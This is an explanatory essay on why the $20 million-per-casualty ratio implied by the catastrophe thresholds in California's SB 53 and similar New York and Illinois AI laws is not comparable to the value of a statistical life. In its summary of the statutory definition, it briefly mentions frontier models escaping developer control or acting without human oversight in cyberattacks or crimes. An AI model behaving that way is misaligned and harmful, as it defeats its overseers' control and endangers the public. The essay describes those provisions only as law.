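# Why the value of a statistical life is a poor yardstick for casualty and damage thresholds in AI rules

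## The two numbers being compared

Laws on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often define a catastrophe as an event that kills or seriously injures more than a stated number of people, or destroys more than a stated value of property. Dividing the property threshold by the casualty threshold gives a figure in dollars per person. Governments also use a figure called the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is the rate at which people trade money for small changes in their own risk of death, scaled up to one expected death. Government economists use it in cost-benefit analysis to weigh the deaths a regulation would prevent against its cost. The VSL is in dollars per expected death, which appears to be the same unit as the figure from the AI law, and it happens to be of similar size, but the similarity may not mean anything.

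### The threshold in three state laws

California enacted its law first, when the governor signed the Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, on 29 September 2025. SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models trained with an extremely large amount of computing power. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will contribute in a material way to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to property damage or losses above $1 billion.

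The harm must come from a single incident, and the model must have contributed to it in one of three ways. The first is giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The second is acting without meaningful human oversight, either in a cyberattack or in a way that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it. The third is escaping the control of its developer or user.

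Call the 50 people the casualty threshold and the $1 billion the damage threshold. The threshold ratio is the second divided by the first:

$1,000,000,000 ÷ 50 people = $20,000,000 per person

Strictly, the count has to reach 51, which would give $19.6 million, but the round figure is close enough.

The "per person" matters more than the rounding because the threshold counts a serious injury the same as a death. An incident with 10 dead and 41 badly hurt crosses the threshold, as does one with 51 badly hurt and nobody dead. Dividing $1 billion by deaths alone gives $100 million in the first case and is impossible in the second. The VSL covers only deaths, so comparing it with $20 million per person assumes that every casualty dies. Summaries can easily drop the injuries. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis of the bill, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025),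 gives the full definition but shortens it in the synopsis to "more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage".

The $1 billion threshold also covers less than the full cost of a disaster. It counts only damage to property, so it includes no sum for the dead and injured. Intangible property counts, but a fall in the value of equity, such as a crash in share prices after an incident, does not.

New York and Illinois use the same numbers as California. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amendment replacing its text on 27 March 2026. The final version takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, sets the thresholds at "more than fifty people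 or more than one billion dollars" and lists the same three kinds of conduct. Accounts of the earlier bill, such as TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*, give 100 or more people, which would halve the ratio. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which began as SB 315 and became law in July 2026, repeats California's definition almost word for word.

The $20 million ratio in the three statutes is closer to one choice that two later legislatures copied than to three independent judgments that the figure is right. Wiley's lawyers describe the New York amendment as a move towards California's law, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois act as modelled substantially on the other two.

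### What the definition does

In all three states, the definition determines what developers must write about and report. Large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, have the heaviest duties. In California, such a company must publish a framework describing how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk, and must comply with it. When it releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risk from its internal use of its models. The definition also determines what a frontier developer may not make materially false statements about, and which dangers certain employees may disclose without retaliation.

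SB 53 does not specify how much a company should spend on safety. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the bill "very light-touch" and noted that it sets no particular standards for the disclosures. A developer has to explain whether and how it deals with catastrophic risks. If the developer finds a dangerous capability, the bill provides no formula for converting 50 potential casualties into a budget for precautions.

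The penalties don't use the ratio either. In California, a large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish a required document or report an incident, makes a forbidden false statement, or breaks its own framework. New York and Illinois allow up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The maximum penalty for concealing an incident would be the same whether 60 or 600 people died.

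The reporting rules in these laws show that the legislatures also cared about the first 50 casualties. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York and Illinois. These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, but they also include any loss of control over a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury, even if only one person is injured.

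The laws do cost developers money. Illinois requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, which Latham & Watkins describes as a first in the United States, and both Illinois and New York charge large developers for the cost of administering their acts. But this money pays for checking and supervision, and nobody calculates the amount from the threshold ratio. If Illinois doubled its damage threshold, the ratio would rise to $40 million per person, but the duty to hire an auditor would stay the same.

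### The value of a statistical life

The VSL is based on what people would pay for small reductions in their risk of death, which economists infer from wages, purchases and surveys. Suppose that 100,000 people each face a 1 in 100,000 risk of dying from a hazard over the next year, and each would pay $142 to remove it. Removing the hazard would prevent one death on average, though nobody can know whose. The group would pay a total of $14.2 million to prevent that one expected death, and this total is the VSL. Dividing one person's payment by the reduction in that person's risk gives the same figure ($142 ÷ 0.00001 = $14.2 million). The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also uses a group of 100,000 to explain the term. No one in the group has offered to pay $14.2 million, and EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation* notes that the VSL is not an estimate of what anyone would pay to prevent the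 certain death of a particular person.

An agency uses the value of a statistical life to decide whether a precaution is worth its cost. For example, a measure that halves a 1% yearly chance of an accident that would kill 60 people lowers the chance by half a percentage point, which prevents 0.3 expected deaths a year. At $14.2 million per death, that benefit is worth about $4.3 million a year, so on that ground alone the measure passes only if it costs less. SB 53 has no step that compares the cost of a precaution with the dollar value of the deaths it would prevent.

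The $142 in the example comes from the US Department of Transportation's current VSL of $14.2 million, for analyses with a base year of 2025. The department's page listing that value has an effective date of 20 March 2026. Its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) sets out the method. The department's value for 2023 was $13.2 million, so a VSL of "about $13 million" is a few years out of date.

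The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) gives a central estimate of $14.1 million for changes in risk that occur in 2026, with a low estimate of $6.6 million and a high estimate of $21.5 million (Kearsley 2026, *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026*).

| Agency | VSL | Price year | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Department of Transportation | $14.2 million | 2025 | Analyses with base year 2025 |
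| HHS (Kearsley) | $14.1 million (low $6.6 million, high $21.5 million) | 2025 | Changes in risk that occur in 2026 |
| EPA | $7.4 million | 2006 | Analysts update it to the year of the analysis |

EPA's figure looks about half as large as the others mainly because it is in 2006 dollars. In early 2026, The Daily Beast's *Trump Goon Issues Jaw Dropping Insult to Value of Human Life* (2026) put the value the agency had been using at roughly $11.7 million, without giving a price year. An agency can also have an official VSL and leave it out of a decision. The same article reported that EPA had just stopped applying the VSL to fine particulate matter and ozone, two of the deadliest air pollutants, and would consider only what the pollution standards cost companies.

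Other governments have similar figures, sometimes under another name. Britain usually uses the value of preventing a fatality (VPF). The thresholds at issue are in American statutes and in dollars, so the American figures are the natural comparison.

### How large the gap is

California's threshold ratio of $20 million is about 41% higher than the Department of Transportation's figure and 42% higher than the HHS central estimate. It is about three times the low HHS estimate and 7% below the high one. So even someone who accepts the comparison in principle can't be sure whether the ratio lies above or below the "true" VSL, because the answer depends on which estimate HHS analysts would pick.

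The gap is also closing by itself. The Department of Transportation adjusts its VSL for prices and real incomes, and the figure rose from $9.1 million for 2012 to $14.2 million for 2025, or about 3.5% a year. If that pace holds, it will reach $20 million around 2035. The $1 billion in SB 53 has no such adjustment. The California Legislature did order a yearly review, with recommendations for updates, of the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not of "catastrophic risk".

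A federal threshold makes a useful contrast. Under the Unfunded Mandates Reform Act of 1995, an agency must generally carry out a cost-benefit analysis before it issues a rule whose mandates may cost state, local and tribal governments, or the private sector, more than $100 million in one year. HHS raises that sum with inflation, and Kearsley puts it at about $193 million in 2025 dollars, in the same document as the VSL. The $193 million helps to determine which rules get an analysis. The VSL goes into the analysis, as the price put on a reduction in risk. California's $1 billion resembles the first of these much more than the second, since it helps to determine which risks a developer has to assess and describe. (It lacks even the inflation adjustment. That is weak evidence about what the legislators had in mind, but it would be an odd omission if they had meant to fix a price for lives.)

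The $20 million and $14.2 million figures can be read in two ways. On the first reading, the gap between them shows something about how the law values lives. A legislature that calls either 50 or so casualties or $1 billion of lost property a catastrophe has treated the two as equally bad, and so has implicitly valued a casualty at about $20 million. California would then be giving people about 40% more weight against property than the Department of Transportation gives them against the cost of a safer road. A critic could ask whether that weight is too high or too low.

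On the other reading, the gap is meaningless because the two figures are different kinds of thing that happen to share a unit. The VSL summarises what people would give up for small reductions in their own risk of death. The $20 million comes from dividing one cut-off in a disclosure law by another, and the legislators may never have done the division. SB 53 has a third cut-off, the $500 million in revenue that makes a developer "large". Dividing that by 50 people gives $10 million per person, but nobody would take the result as the value of a life.

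## What the value of a statistical life measures

### From lives to risks

The American economist Thomas Schelling introduced the value of a statistical life (VSL) in his essay *The life you save may be your own* (1968). At that time, analysts usually put a dollar value on a saved life by adding up the person's future earnings. Schelling objected that this leaves out a person's own wish to stay alive. A medical treatment that let people live to 80 instead of 70 would be worth almost nothing by that method, because few people in their seventies have jobs. *Guidance on Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life* (Trottenberg and Rivkin, 2013), which sets out the US Department of Transportation's current method, adds that people don't value their family and friends mainly for what they earn.

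Another approach was to work out what the government already seemed to be paying to save lives. Conversable Economist's *The Origins of the Value of a Statistical Life Concept* (2014), a blog post, includes an example from the US Air Force. An analyst named Carlson took the cost of a system for saving pilots, assumed it would save one to three lives a year, and concluded that the Air Force valued a pilot's life at no less than $1.17 million to $9.0 million. Dividing California's damage threshold by its casualty threshold also infers the value of a life from an official choice. Unlike the Air Force, which had spent money to save pilots, California's legislators spent nothing when they wrote $1 billion into a definition.

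Schelling asked what the people at risk would themselves pay for a little more safety. When a government decides whether to build a crash barrier, nobody knows whom the barrier will save. It would slightly lower every road user's chance of dying, and people already weigh small chances of dying against money when they choose a car or take a job. Banzhaf (2014), in *The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life*, credits Schelling with the crucial step of thinking about risks instead of individual lives. He also thinks Schelling hoped this step would avoid the moral problem of pricing life, but that it made the problem worse.

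### The formula

Suppose that a person has wealth w and a chance p of dying over the next year. Economists describe how good an outcome is for her with a number called utility. Let u(w) be her utility if she lives with wealth w, and v(w) her utility if she dies and leaves w behind, which she may care about if she has children. Her expected utility is the average of the two, weighted by their chances:

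EU = (1 − p) u(w) + p v(w)

Now lower her risk by a tiny amount Δp and take away just enough money, Δw, to leave her exactly as well off as before. The lower risk raises her expected utility by [u(w) − v(w)] Δp. The lost money reduces it by [(1 − p) u′(w) + p v′(w)] Δw. Here u′(w) is the utility she gets from one more dollar if she lives, and v′(w) is the utility of leaving one more dollar behind if she dies. Setting the gain equal to the loss and solving for Δw/Δp gives:

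VSL = [u(w) − v(w)] / [(1 − p) u′(w) + p v′(w)]

The numerator is the difference in a person's utility between living and dying. The denominator is the utility of an extra dollar, averaged over both outcomes and weighted by the probability of each. Dividing the numerator by the denominator converts the difference in utility into dollars per unit of risk.

The formula implies that a richer person usually has a higher VSL, because an extra dollar matters less to her, so she gives it up more easily. It also implies that the VSL is a slope, the rate at which she would trade money for safety at her current wealth and risk. That rate may well not hold for larger changes in risk, just as a driver doing 60 miles an hour may well stop after one mile.

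Trottenberg and Rivkin treat the rate at which people trade money for lower risk as constant for the small risks that most regulations affect. They assume that a person who would pay $1,000 to cut her yearly risk of death by 1 in 10,000 would pay $5,000 to cut it by 5 in 10,000. They warn that this assumption fails once the payment becomes a substantial part of her yearly income. At today's value of $14.2 million per statistical life, that happens at fairly small risk reductions, since a reduction of 1 in 1,000 would cost $14,200 a year.

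### Large risks

A made-up example shows how far the slope can mislead. Give the person $1.8 million, counting everything she owns and expects to earn. Assume that money is no use to her once she is dead, so v = 0, and that her utility while alive is u(w) = ln(w/k), where ln is the natural logarithm. With this function, every doubling of her wealth adds the same amount of utility. The constant k sets how much better living is than dying. To give her a VSL of $14.2 million when her risk is close to zero, k has to be about $675. (In the model, a person with $675 is indifferent between living and dying, which nobody should take literally.)

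With these numbers, L = ln(w/k) is about 7.89. Her willingness to pay, the most she would pay to remove a risk r, is w(1 − e^(−rL)). Her willingness to accept, the least she would take to accept the same risk, is w(e^(rL/(1−r)) − 1).

| Risk of death | VSL × risk | Willingness to pay to remove it | Willingness to accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $142 | $142 | $142 |
| 1% | $142,000 | $137,000 | $149,000 |
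| 10% | $1.42 million | $982,000 | $2.5 million |
| 50% | $7.1 million | $1.77 million | $4.8 billion |
| Certain death | $14.2 million | Just under $1.8 million | No sum is enough |

At 1 in 100,000 all three figures agree to the dollar, and at 1% they are still fairly close, but at 50% they differ widely. Her willingness to pay levels off because she can't pay more than the $1.8 million she has, whatever her utility function. Her willingness to accept rises steeply because compensation is worth something only if she survives to spend it, which becomes less likely as the risk grows. The lack of any limit in the last row depends on setting v to zero. A parent who cared a great deal about what her children inherited might accept a finite sum.

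So $14.2 million isn't what this person would pay to escape certain death, or what she would accept as payment to die. The textbook chapter *Valuing Life* treats certain death as different in kind from a small risk, and points out that society disapproves of suicide but accepts people buying a compact car when a larger one would be safer.

Whether to use willingness to pay or willingness to accept depends on who has a right to what. Someone who buys a safer car is paying to remove a risk, so willingness to pay is the natural measure. If a company exposes people to a danger they never agreed to, it makes more sense to ask how much money they would accept to bear it. In theory, the choice hardly matters for small risks. *Best Practices for the Treatment of a Statistical Life* (Houser and Sunstein, 2024), a memo to economists at the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), uses a single example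 for both measures, $132 for a risk of 1 in 100,000, based on the $13.2 million VSL of the time.

The VSL can still be used for a disaster that kills many people. Suppose there is a 1% yearly chance of an accident that kills 60 people, who could be anyone in a population of 340 million. Each person's risk is then about 1 in 570 million, which is far inside the range where the slope works. Each would pay about 2.5 cents to remove that risk, or $8.5 million in total, which equals 0.6 expected deaths at $14.2 million each. The slope fails when the danger falls heavily on a few people, such as the staff of one laboratory or the residents of one street. It also fails if someone applies it after the accident, when 60 people have died and their risk is no longer small.

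The VSL also depends on a person's initial risk of death. Pratt and Zeckhauser (1996), in *Willingness to Pay*, called this the dead-anyway effect. A person who will probably die has little reason to save her money, so she will pay more for the same improvement in her chances. In the example, the VSL is $14.2 million divided by (1 − p). It is $14.3 million for someone with a 1% risk of death and $28.4 million for someone with a 50% risk, even though both have the same wealth and tastes.

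Pratt and Zeckhauser thought that governments should correct for this effect by spending on safety what a rational person without insurance would choose when facing lotteries over his future health and wealth. Breyer and Felder (2005) reexamined the effect in *Mortality Risk and the Value of a Statistical Life*. An earlier version of the paper attributed it to missing markets for annuities and life insurance. An annuity pays out only while its owner is alive, so a person who can buy one needn't leave unspent money behind. The effect is too small to matter for ordinary road or workplace risks, but it matters more for people already in serious danger, so no single VSL applies to all of them.

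### How economists estimate it

Nobody sells small reductions in the risk of death on their own, so economists have to infer the price, mostly from wages or surveys.

A wage study compares the pay of workers in more and less dangerous jobs, after allowing for other things that affect pay. If workers who face an extra 1 in 10,000 risk of death each year earn $900 a year more than similar workers in safer jobs, the implied VSL is $9 million. Kniesner, Viscusi, Woock and Ziliak published a study of this kind in 2012, using data that followed the same people over several years. Such data let economists see how one person's pay changes when she changes jobs, so they don't have to compare different people, who may differ in how much risk they accept. The study's VSL estimates ranged from $4 million to $10 million in 2001 dollars, which Trottenberg and Rivkin convert to $5.2 million to $12.9 million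 in 2012 dollars.

Wage studies assume that workers know how dangerous their jobs are. A worker who underestimates the danger will accept too small a premium, so the study will produce a low value for her life. Researchers can also misjudge the danger, because they have only averages for an industry or occupation, and an experienced worker may understand the dangers of her own site better than they do.

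The Department of Transportation relies entirely on wage studies. On the advice of five economists, it considered only recent studies that used a complete government count of fatal workplace accidents. Trottenberg and Rivkin list 15 of these and use nine. Today's figure is based on the average of those nine, $9.14 million in 2012 dollars.

The department left out six studies, including two with estimates of $21.65 million and $36.17 million, which it called implausibly high. In one of them, the author acknowledged that his estimates were very high, so the department was probably reasonable to exclude them. But if it had kept both, the average would have been about $12.7 million, and its yearly adjustments would have raised that to just under $20 million by 2025. California's threshold ratio would then appear to match the official VSL almost perfectly, even though California's law would be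 the same.

In a survey, researchers describe a risk and ask people what they would pay to reduce it. In contingent valuation, they ask about a single reduction, and in a choice experiment, they ask people to choose between packages that differ in price and safety. Surveys can cover risks that labour markets do not price, such as the risk of cancer from polluted air. But the answers are hypothetical, and they tend not to rise in proportion to the risk. Someone who would pay $100 to avoid a risk of 1 in 100,000 ought to pay close to $200 to avoid twice that risk. If she offers $120, her answers imply a VSL of $10 million for the smaller risk and $6 million for the larger one.

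Alberini and Ščasný ran the same survey about cancer risks in the Czech Republic in 2014 and 2019 to test how stable the answers were. The VSL rose by 41%, which they attributed to higher incomes and less dread of cancer. In a repeated survey in China, Hammitt and colleagues found that the VSL grew 25-fold in 11 years. Incomes in China also rose quickly, but they would explain the whole increase only if the VSL rose by about 3% for every 1% rise in income, which is high compared with other studies.

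### Why national figures differ

In 2025, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, published the largest comparison of VSL studies so far. *Mortality Risk Valuation in Policy Assessment* covers more than 4,000 estimates from 277 studies in 49 countries. The OECD reports that American agencies have mostly based their estimates on market behaviour, while European governments have mostly used surveys. Official values in the United States and Canada are higher than European ones even after adjusting for income.

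The method makes a large difference. The OECD's *Meta-analysis method and preliminary unadjusted VSL estimates*, the statistical chapter of the same report, gives an average for each method across all countries, in 2022 dollars:

| Method | Average VSL |
|---|---|
| Wage studies | $8.4 million |
| Choice experiments | $6.5 million |
| Contingent valuation | $4.2 million |
| Purchases of safety products | $3.5 million |

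These averages don't adjust for income, and researchers have used some methods more than others in poor countries, so part of the spread reflects income rather than method. Still, the highest and lowest figures both come from people's actual behaviour. That makes it hard to argue that American figures are higher simply because American agencies rely on behaviour and European agencies rely on surveys. An agency that used sales of bicycle helmets and smoke detectors would probably get a lower VSL than one that used surveys.

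The value also depends on the age of the studies behind it. The European Union's figures come from reviews in a research project that reported in 2005. As of 2024, Canada's Treasury Board still told departments to use C$8 million, which came from literature before 2004, although a newer analysis suggested C$13 million. New Zealand's transport agency raised its VSL from NZ$5 million in 2022 to NZ$12.5 million in 2023, an increase that presumably doesn't reflect an equally large change in people's fear of dying. Practice also varies within Britain, where the 2022 edition of the Treasury's general manual for appraising policies lists no VPF, only a value for a year of life in good health, while the transport ministry keeps its own official VPF.

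The OECD's analysts combined recent studies of every kind and found that most of the gap between America and Europe disappeared. The OECD's *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis* gives $8.5 million for the United States and $8.4 million for the European Union, both in 2022 dollars. The organisation's previous report, in 2012, used only surveys and gave a European figure equal to $5.1 million in 2022 dollars. The new European figure is 65% higher, mainly because the analysts used different studies and better statistics.

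Income explains most of the difference in VSL between rich and poor countries. The OECD recommends scaling the VSL in proportion to national income per person, and its estimate for low- and middle-income countries is only about $1 million. The VSL measures what people would give up, and people in those countries have less money to give up. SB 53 doesn't adjust for income, so 51 casualties cross its threshold whatever the victims earned. Income explains the transatlantic figures less well, because Americans are considerably richer than Europeans on average but have almost the same VSL in the new report. The OECD's analysts suspect that other differences, which their data don't capture, affect the figures.

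The OECD's $8.5 million and the Department of Transportation's $12.5 million are both estimates for the United States in 2022, and the second is 47% higher. That gap between two respectable estimates is larger than the one between the department's VSL and California's ratio.

The true figure may also be far lower than any of these. Researchers and journals may prefer to publish some results over others, which would distort the published average. Doucouliagos and colleagues estimated that correcting for this would cut the average from wage studies by 70% to 80%, and Masterman and Viscusi found a reduction of about 90% for surveys. The OECD made no correction because the statistical methods for detecting the problem have limits and no existing guidance recommends correcting for it. *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life* draws on studies that adjust for publication bias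 and still arrives at $9.6 million for the United States, so the size of the correction is in dispute.

### Injuries

Where California's threshold counts a serious injury the same as a death, the Department of Transportation counts it as a fraction of one. Trottenberg and Rivkin give these fractions, shown here with the dollar values that they produce from the current VSL:

| Injury | Fraction of the VSL | Value at $14.2 million |
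|---|---|---|
| Minor | 0.003 | $43,000 |
| Moderate | 0.047 | $667,000 |
| Serious | 0.105 | $1.5 million |
| Severe | 0.266 | $3.8 million |
| Critical | 0.593 | $8.4 million |
| Unsurvivable | 1.000 | $14.2 million |

The department bases these fractions on the share of a healthy remaining life that a victim typically loses, and multiplies them by the VSL. It doesn't derive them directly from what people would pay, because economists have estimated willingness to pay for an average injury that causes a lost day of work, but not for the whole range from a sprained wrist to a broken spine. Trottenberg and Rivkin tell analysts to report deaths and injuries separately as well as together, because the two values are estimated by partly different methods.

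By these figures, 51 deaths would come to $724 million, and 51 injuries of the kind the department calls serious would come to $76 million. Either casualty count would cross California's threshold. A threshold that followed the VSL would count about ten serious injuries as one death.

### What agencies say the figure is not

David Houser and Cass Sunstein wrote a 2024 memo when Houser was the chief regulatory economist at DHS and Sunstein was a senior counselor to the department's secretary. They advised the department's economists to consider explaining briefly, whenever they use the VSL, that it is an attempt to value reductions in small risks and doesn't mean that any particular person's life is worth $13.2 million.

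They also reminded the economists that dollar costs and benefits, including those based on the VSL, shouldn't by themselves decide whether a regulation is justified. A statute may require or forbid the regulation regardless of its costs and benefits. Houser and Sunstein also list equity, human dignity, fairness, and who gains and who loses as considerations that are hard to price.

Trottenberg and Rivkin write that their values "do not establish a threshold dividing justifiable from unjustifiable actions". The official VSL lies between $13 million and $15 million, but this doesn't make a project right if it costs $13 million per death prevented or wrong if it costs $15 million. Officials can only be more or less confident that a project's benefits exceed its costs. Under SB 53's casualty threshold, by contrast, a single casualty can decide whether an incident counts as catastrophic.

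The name causes much of the confusion, and several economists have tried to replace it. In 2010 Trudy Ann Cameron proposed the phrase "willingness to swap" money for "microrisks". She argued that the public takes "value" to mean intrinsic worth and "lives" to mean actual lives, and that adding "statistical" can't correct both misunderstandings. Others prefer "value of reduced mortality risk". Britain and Canada both use names that refer to preventing a fatality, which avoid the word "life" but still use a whole death as the unit. The Department of Transportation has kept the old name because researchers and other agencies use it.

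Ronald Howard's micromort, a one-in-a-million chance of death, would help more. At the current VSL of $14.2 million, avoiding one micromort is worth $14.20. If the department published that figure instead, it would mean the same thing, but few people would think to compare it with $1 billion divided by 50. This suggests that much of the comparison's appeal comes from the way economists scale the figure up, though it doesn't prove the comparison wrong, since anyone could multiply $14.20 by a million.

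### Two decisions in 2026

The VSL in a regulation is partly a measurement and partly a convention of rule-writing. The Department of Transportation uses one national figure for people of every age and income, although Trottenberg and Rivkin acknowledge that economists can now produce separate estimates for different groups. They chose a single figure partly because transport rules affect a broad cross-section of people and partly for what they call policy reasons. Two federal agencies changed their own conventions early in 2026.

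In April 2024, the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which regulates goods such as toys and window blinds, issued guidance that set the VSL for people under 18 at $26 million, twice the adult figure. The Commission's economists were to use the higher figure when they tested how sensitive their results were to their assumptions. In a notice in the Federal Register (2026), the US government's official journal, the Commission withdrew the guidance on 24 February and went back to one figure for all ages. For almost two years, then, the agency's VSL for children was 30% above California's threshold ratio, while its VSL for adults was 35% below it.

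Some of the Commission's reasons concerned the evidence for the doubling, which came from four survey studies of groups such as parents in Milan and in Orlando, Florida. The studies asked about deaths from cancer, respiratory disease and contaminated food, but none asked about dangerous products. The guidance also implied that the value of protecting a teenager would halve on her eighteenth birthday.

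Other reasons had little to do with what anyone would pay. The Commission wanted to match other agencies, avoid losing in court, and avoid seeming to inflate the benefits of its own rules. It also worried that the same reasoning could lead it to give older people's safety a lower priority. EPA had tried a lower value for people over 65 in 2003, and agencies have avoided such discounts since the outcry that followed. The Commission cited no new survey of parents. It said it could still give priority to children's safety as a matter of policy, without changing the number.

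EPA stopped applying the VSL to fine particles and ozone, a change it announced in the preamble to a 15 January rule on emissions from combustion turbines. According to a legal commentary published by Mondaq (2026), the agency reasoned that dollar figures for avoided health harms implied more certainty than the evidence supported. EPA would still estimate emission reductions in tons, but would not convert the health benefits into money while it considered other methods.

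Writing for Harvard's school of public health, Feldscher (2026), in *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution*, described the result as a system that considers only the costs to industry. The commentary on Mondaq disputes that the turbine limits themselves now rest on a zero value for human health. The part of the Clean Air Act behind the turbine rule tells EPA to find the best technology that works in practice, taking its cost into account. A federal appeals court ruled in 1973 that this doesn't require comparing costs with benefits in dollars. Under the previous administration, EPA's proposal didn't base the turbine limits on such a comparison either.

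The commentary is probably right about the law, but the change still matters for how officials and the public judge these rules. The OECD cites a White House review of 115 major federal regulations in which lower risks of death made up 70% of total benefits, mainly because of cleaner air. EPA has therefore removed the VSL from the area where it had the greatest effect on the totals. The agency changed its accounting that January, but Americans were still willing to pay for cleaner air.

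## Whether "so many people or so many dollars" sets an exchange rate

Economists calculate the VSL from the money people give up for a little more safety, so it is an exchange rate. The $20 million figure drawn from SB 53 isn't one, because the law joins its casualty and damage thresholds with "or", and more of one harm can't make up for less of the other.

Many airlines have a similar rule for luggage, charging extra for a suitcase that weighs more than 23 kilograms or whose length, width and height add up to more than 158 centimetres. Dividing the first limit by the second gives about 146 grams per centimetre. But a passenger whose bag is a kilogram too heavy can't avoid the fee by bringing a smaller bag that weighs the same, so the airline isn't trading weight for size at that rate.

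### A line and a corner

A rule that traded casualties against money would add them up. Suppose a legislature put a value of v dollars on each casualty, and called an incident catastrophic when its casualties and property damage together came to more than $1 billion. For an incident with N casualties and D dollars of damage, the test would be:

vN + D > $1,000,000,000

On a graph with casualties on the horizontal axis and damage on the vertical axis, the boundary of this rule is a straight line with slope −v. Each extra casualty lowers the damage required for an incident to count as catastrophic by v dollars, so v is the exchange rate between casualties and damage. If v is $20 million, the line runs from $1 billion of damage with no casualties to 50 casualties with no damage.

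SB 53 uses a different test:

N > 50 or D > $1,000,000,000

On the same graph, this boundary runs flat at $1 billion from zero to 50 casualties and then drops straight down. Along either part, more of one harm doesn't reduce how much of the other an incident needs, so the boundary has no slope that could serve as a price. The $20 million is the slope of a diagonal joining the boundary's two ends, a line SB 53 doesn't use.

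The incidents that SB 53 leaves out fill a rectangle on the graph, and the diagonal cuts it in half. Half of those combinations would therefore count as catastrophic under a rule that valued a casualty at $20 million. For example, an incident with 30 casualties and $600 million of damage passes neither of SB 53's thresholds, but it would come to $1.2 billion under that rule.

The mismatch is just as clear with the Department of Transportation's values of $14.2 million for a death and about $1.5 million for a serious injury. The table assumes that a frontier model contributed to each incident in one of the ways the law covers.

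| Incident | Total at the department's values | Catastrophic under SB 53? |
|---|---|---|
| 49 deaths and $999 million of damage | $1.69 billion | No |
| 30 deaths and $600 million of damage | $1.03 billion | No |
| No casualties and $1.01 billion of damage | $1.01 billion | Yes |
| 51 deaths and no damage | $724 million | Yes |
| 51 serious injuries and no damage | $76 million | Yes |

The first row's incident is about 22 times as costly as the last row's, but only the last row's counts as catastrophic under the law.

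An exchange rate would also give every casualty some weight. Under SB 53, when property damage is below $1 billion, the first 50 casualties don't affect how an incident is classified. The 51st changes the classification, and another 500 after that make no further difference.

A drafter who started from the VSL would have chosen different numbers. At $14.2 million per death, $1 billion corresponds to about 70 deaths, and 50 deaths correspond to $710 million. The drafter would also have had to write "together" instead of "or", so that deaths and damage counted toward a single total.

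If a rule joins the two thresholds with "or", a developer only has to estimate the casualties and the damage separately. If the rule instead set one threshold for their sum, somebody would have to put a price on each death and injury before the developer could tell which risks the law covered.

### When the ratio would mean something

The ratio could still reflect a judgment about people and money if the drafters had chosen two thresholds they considered equally bad. Suppose legislators had decided that an incident destroying $1 billion of property was as serious as one that killed or badly hurt 50 people. The rule would still apply each threshold separately, but legislators would have valued those 50 casualties at an average of $20 million each.

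SB 53's treatment of injuries makes it hard to believe that its casualty and damage thresholds were meant to be equally bad. Fifty-one deaths, 51 serious injuries and slightly more than $1 billion of damage all just meet the definition. They can't all be equally bad unless a serious injury is as bad as a death. At most, legislators could have had in mind a typical incident with some mixture of dead and injured, and judged it about as bad as $1 billion of damage.

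Drafters can also choose the two thresholds without comparing them. A poisoning could kill hundreds of people without damaging any buildings, and a cyberattack could destroy billions of dollars' worth of equipment without hurting anyone. A law meant to cover both needs one test for casualties and another for damage, and drafters can choose each number for different reasons.

Suppose officials want to cover the worst 1% of deadly incidents and the worst 1% of expensive ones. From past disasters, they find that the worst 1% of deadly incidents each harmed more than 50 people, and the worst 1% of expensive incidents each destroyed more than $1 billion of property. They would set the same thresholds as California, and the ratio would be $20 million per person, even though they never compared harm to people with damage to property. If expensive incidents later became more common, they would raise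 the damage threshold. The ratio would rise too, without anyone changing their mind about the value of life.

So the ratio records a judgment only if the drafters arrived at the two numbers by comparing them.

### How 100 people became 50

SB 1047, the predecessor to SB 53 that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, paired "mass casualties" with at least $500 million of damage without giving a number of casualties. Nobody can calculate a ratio from that, because it would be $10 million per person if mass casualties start at 50 people and $50 million if they start at 10.

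The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for a hearing on 16 July 2025, describes the bill as it stood on 8 July. That version defined a catastrophic risk as death or serious injury to more than 100 people, or more than $1 billion in "damage to rights in money or property", a ratio of $10 million per person. The analysis also lists amendments that the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, had agreed to. They lower the casualty threshold from 100 people to 50 and keep the $1 billion, which doubles the ratio to $20 million per person.

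The staff explained most of the important amendments at length. They added a revenue test of $100 million to avoid burdening small startups. They wanted developers to report imminent dangers within 24 hours because the police can respond faster than the Attorney General. They delayed independent audits until 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow. They gave no such explanation for the casualty threshold, which seems to belong with what they called "clarifying, technical, and cleanup amendments".

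The staff commented on the size of the thresholds only once, writing that the "high threshold" meant the bill would capture only "the most dire situations". They were referring to the old threshold of 100 people, although the same document cut it to 50. They didn't discuss whether 50 was still high enough.

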